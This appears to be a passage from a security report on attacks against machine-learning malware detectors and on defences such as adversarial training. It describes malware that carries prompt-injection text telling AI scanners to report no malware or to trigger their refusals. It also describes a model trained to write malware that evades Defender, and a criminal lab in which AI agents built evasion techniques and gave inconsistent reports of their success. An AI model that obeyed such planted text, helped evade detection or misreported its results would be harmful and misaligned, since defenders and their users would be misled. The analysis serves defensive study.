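The Cylance bypass, which Skylight's researchers found by studying the product, is still one of the best-documented cases. In-house development is the only one of the three defences that Cylance is known to have used.

Skylight reported that the bypass worked close to 90% of the time. The CERT Coordination Center cites a reported success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. The rates may differ because the testers used different malware. CERT's analysts considered the attack easy whether the rate was 85% or 50%, even for unsophisticated attackers.

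BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, announced three fixes. Its engineers added checks for manipulated features to the software that extracts features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The announcement does not mention adversarial training or a reference copy.

Removing features may have helped most, since the choice of features accounted for nearly all the robustness in Gimenez and colleagues' tests. CERT's analysts expected the update to stop Skylight's particular text and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" still let attackers evade detection. They advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with public attack toolkits.

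### Two cases from 2025

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malicious program called Skynet to VirusTotal. The program contained an instruction for any language model that examined it to report finding no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program as rudimentary and half-finished, perhaps an experiment. When Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored the instruction and continued the analysis.

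Skynet is therefore recorded only as an attempt. The test also used two general-purpose models in the researchers' own set-up, so it does not show how any of the three defences would have performed.

A demonstration against Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a corporate security product, was more successful that summer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank spent three months and about $1,500 training Qwen 2.5, an openly available language model, to write malware that Defender would miss. About 8% of the model's attempts evaded Defender completely. Avery put the rate at under 1% for Anthropic's AI and under 0.5% for DeepSeek's.

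The 8% counts newly written programs instead of altered malware, so it is not an attack success rate in the usual sense. It may still be high enough for an attacker who can test programs before using them. If the attempts were independent, 28 of them would give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

Microsoft Defender had combined many different models for years, so this layering evidently did not remove every weakness. Tom's Hardware published its article before Outflank presented the work and did not report which layers failed or whether any of the models had adversarial training.

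### Cases from 2026

In June 2026 the security firm Sophos reported in *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* that criminals were doing much the same thing with ready-made AI tools. They had built a laboratory for testing malware against security software from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. One AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, did the main work and set rules for the other agents. Another tested the malware, and people reviewed the results and decided what to try next. Sophos links the work to known ransomware and data-theft operations.

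The group built nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 techniques. The agents first reported that most of them failed, and later that almost all of them succeeded. But the test records do not necessarily support the later report, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy, so the true success rate is unknown.

Sophos discovered the laboratory because an unfamiliar computer had appeared in a customer's account and malicious files in the computer's test folder were setting off alerts. Of these cases, this is probably the closest to a success for monitoring, since the attackers' own testing exposed them, but it worked only because the test machine was connected to Sophos. Sophos does not report whether the targeted detectors had adversarial training.

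Text aimed at AI analysts also became more common in 2026. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) describes malicious code with text meant to trigger a scanner's safety rules, so that the scanner stops before it reaches the harmful part. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the research team SentinelLabs found text aimed at AI tools in a program linked to North Korea.

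ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a similar attempt by the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099, in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The script's real purpose was to install further malware. The text suggests that the group expected the target to have an AI scanner, but it does not prove that the attempt worked.

The best estimate of how well such text works comes from the security firm Cisco Talos, where Fetterman traced the technique through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective versions steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The tests were too different to compare this figure directly with the 1.0% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 within 15 tries.

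Adding the text takes little effort, and malware authors copy it from one another. Fetterman identifies FRUITSHELL as the first example, earlier than Skynet, which Check Point's researchers had thought was the first. Fetterman also found FRUITSHELL's comment copied word for word in nine other scripts by at least four attackers.

However, adding the text could make malware easier to catch if the defender looks for it. A language model has to be able to read the text, so other software can search for it too. Cisco Talos does this and treats the text as a warning sign.

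### What suppliers report about their own defences

Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes around 30 models running in parallel in Defender's cloud service. Microsoft updated most of the models daily, and some used millions of features. The service combined the models' results with rules about files' reputations and lists of allowed files, and returned a verdict in a fraction of a second. An attacker would have to fool this whole combination, not just one model, to get malware through.

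Microsoft also faced real poisoning attempts. According to the abstract of the conference talk *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Black Hat, 2018), attackers sent fake telemetry, the data that customers' computers report back, to make malware seem harmless. According to the talk's slides (Parikh, 2018), the attackers had guessed some of the main features, such as those based on digital certificates. Microsoft responded by adding models that used other features, which filtered the fake data out of the training set.

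Parikh's slides give a rare comparison of the same working system with and without a defence, in this case the added models. They compare the share of traffic the system classified between February and May 2017. But a system can classify more traffic without classifying it correctly, so the comparison does not establish how many attacks the models stopped.

Microsoft later added three monotonic models to Defender. One of them blocks malware that nothing else in the product blocks, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. The model therefore seems useful, though not necessarily because it is monotonic. Any new model might catch malware that the others miss, including malware that nobody designed to evade them.

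The clearest account of adversarial training at a large supplier is *Collaborative Research by Microsoft and NVIDIA on Real-Time Immunity* (Starosta, Allen and Varma, 2025). It describes continuously training "threat and defense models" together, which is close to the contest between AI systems that Taddeo and colleagues had in mind. The resulting detector examines live traffic for malicious content. The table gives the results.

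| Hardware | Time per request | Requests per second | Accuracy on "adversarial benchmarks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | 1,239.67 ms | 0.81 | Not given |
| Graphics processor | 17.8 ms | 57 | Not given |
| Graphics processor with further optimisation | 7.67 ms | Over 130 | Above 95% |

The extra speed matters because a detector that takes more than a second per request would hold up a busy website. At 130 requests a second, the optimised version could check about 11 million requests a day, compared with about 70,000 on the ordinary processor.

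The 95% accuracy figure is much harder to interpret. Starosta and colleagues call the test inputs "representative" but do not name the benchmarks, describe the attacks, give the number of inputs or say whether the attacker adapted to the detector. They also give no result for the same model without adversarial training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed to the accuracy.

They also do not give a false positive rate, which matters a great deal at 11 million requests a day. In November 2025 the detector was apparently not yet protecting customers, since the post says the work "will enable" Microsoft to deploy it.

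Suppliers choose what to publish and have little reason to disclose weaknesses. For example, BlackBerry's announcement about the Cylance bypass gave no success rate, although Cylance's own figure of 50% appeared in CERT's public warning.

### What companies do

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. Ten of the 28 relied on AI services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and only two built their systems without existing toolkits or platforms.

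An organisation can use a toolkit and still develop its models in-house, but Taddeo and colleagues wanted standards to prevent the use of outside services to develop models. More than a third of these organisations would therefore have had to change how they worked. Kumar and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent industry as a whole, and most of the organisations probably did not supply security tools.

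*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners led by Kathrin Grosse, concludes that machine-learning security incidents are less common than other security incidents but might be worth monitoring. The number of protective measures an organisation had depended strongly on its exposure to threats, among other factors. The survey also cites two smaller studies. One interviewed 15 practitioners and found evidence of rudimentary attacks on AI. In the other, 83 participants showed little awareness of security in general or of machine-learning security in particular.

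Low awareness makes the survey results less reassuring, because people can only report incidents they have noticed. A newer questionnaire, in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), has the same limitation because it asks respondents whether they have "encountered" a security issue related to machine learning during a project. Someone whose detector has let altered malware through for a year without their noticing could honestly answer no.

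None of these figures measures the share of companies that use adversarial training or compare their models with a reference copy. It is therefore unclear whether a standard that made both compulsory would require a small adjustment or a complete change from most suppliers.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many attacks in research papers use gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of an input would affect the model's output. Computing them requires access to the internals of the model or of a surrogate model. In 2022 Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify any attacker who did so in practice.

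*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network monitoring. Outsiders cannot see inside a company's monitor, which is not designed to answer their queries, and the links between traffic features limit what they can change. The most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the model. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks on these monitors are expensive and bring little benefit.

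Recorded crimes fit this picture well. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. The app's valid digital signature at first kept checks on the file itself from flagging it, but other checks, including an analysis of its behaviour, then led the product to block it. The same report describes ransomware called FunkSec that simply tries to switch off Windows Defender.

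Continuous monitoring could help when a detector has stopped running, because a tool that suddenly stops returning verdicts is clearly different from its clone. Adversarial training cannot help in that case.

The argument has two weaknesses, however. Investigators usually see only the finished file, and they may not be able to tell from it whether the attacker chose the changes by gradients, trial and error or luck. An attacker who used gradients successfully might also leave no file to investigate.

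Attackers may also be able to get similar results without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* suggests that an attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best ones. In the REPLICANT tests, even randomly chosen pieces of harmless code got most malware past the detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues' argument therefore seems a better reason to choose the attacks used in training carefully than to give up adversarial training.

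### Does AI change what attackers do?

AI makes trial and error easier. Outflank did not need access to Defender's internals, and the criminals Sophos found were testing their malware directly against the security products. Neither case contradicts Apruzzese and colleagues. But if real attackers use simple tricks, a tool that can invent, build and test dozens of them is a more immediate problem for suppliers than better gradient attacks.

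There is little sign yet that this has happened on a large scale. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 38 cases involving AI between July 2025 and June 2026. In 35 of them, attackers exploited AI products or brands, mostly by offering fake versions of popular AI software. In the other three, including the laboratory for evading detection, attackers had used AI as a tool or probably had.

Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, from programs written by language models to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and Palo Alto Networks' products detected them all. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with AI branding. Unit 42 concludes that the AI component affects how malware is written but does not help it evade detection.

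That conclusion may already be out of date. Unit 42 published it in August 2026, but its customer data ended in June 2025, before Outflank's demonstration and the criminals' laboratory. The perfect detection rate also partly reflects how Unit 42 chose the samples. It started with programs researchers had already identified as malware, which excluded any that had fooled everyone.

The criminals in the Sophos case kept a test machine with no security product so they could compare results with and without one. Suppliers could similarly learn a lot by running a hardened and an unhardened version of a detector on the same live traffic and investigating the files on which they disagreed. The closest published example is probably the study of Magika, Gmail's file-type model, which tested the model with and without adversarial training. But the study covers only one component of Gmail's defences,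 and researchers designed the attacks.
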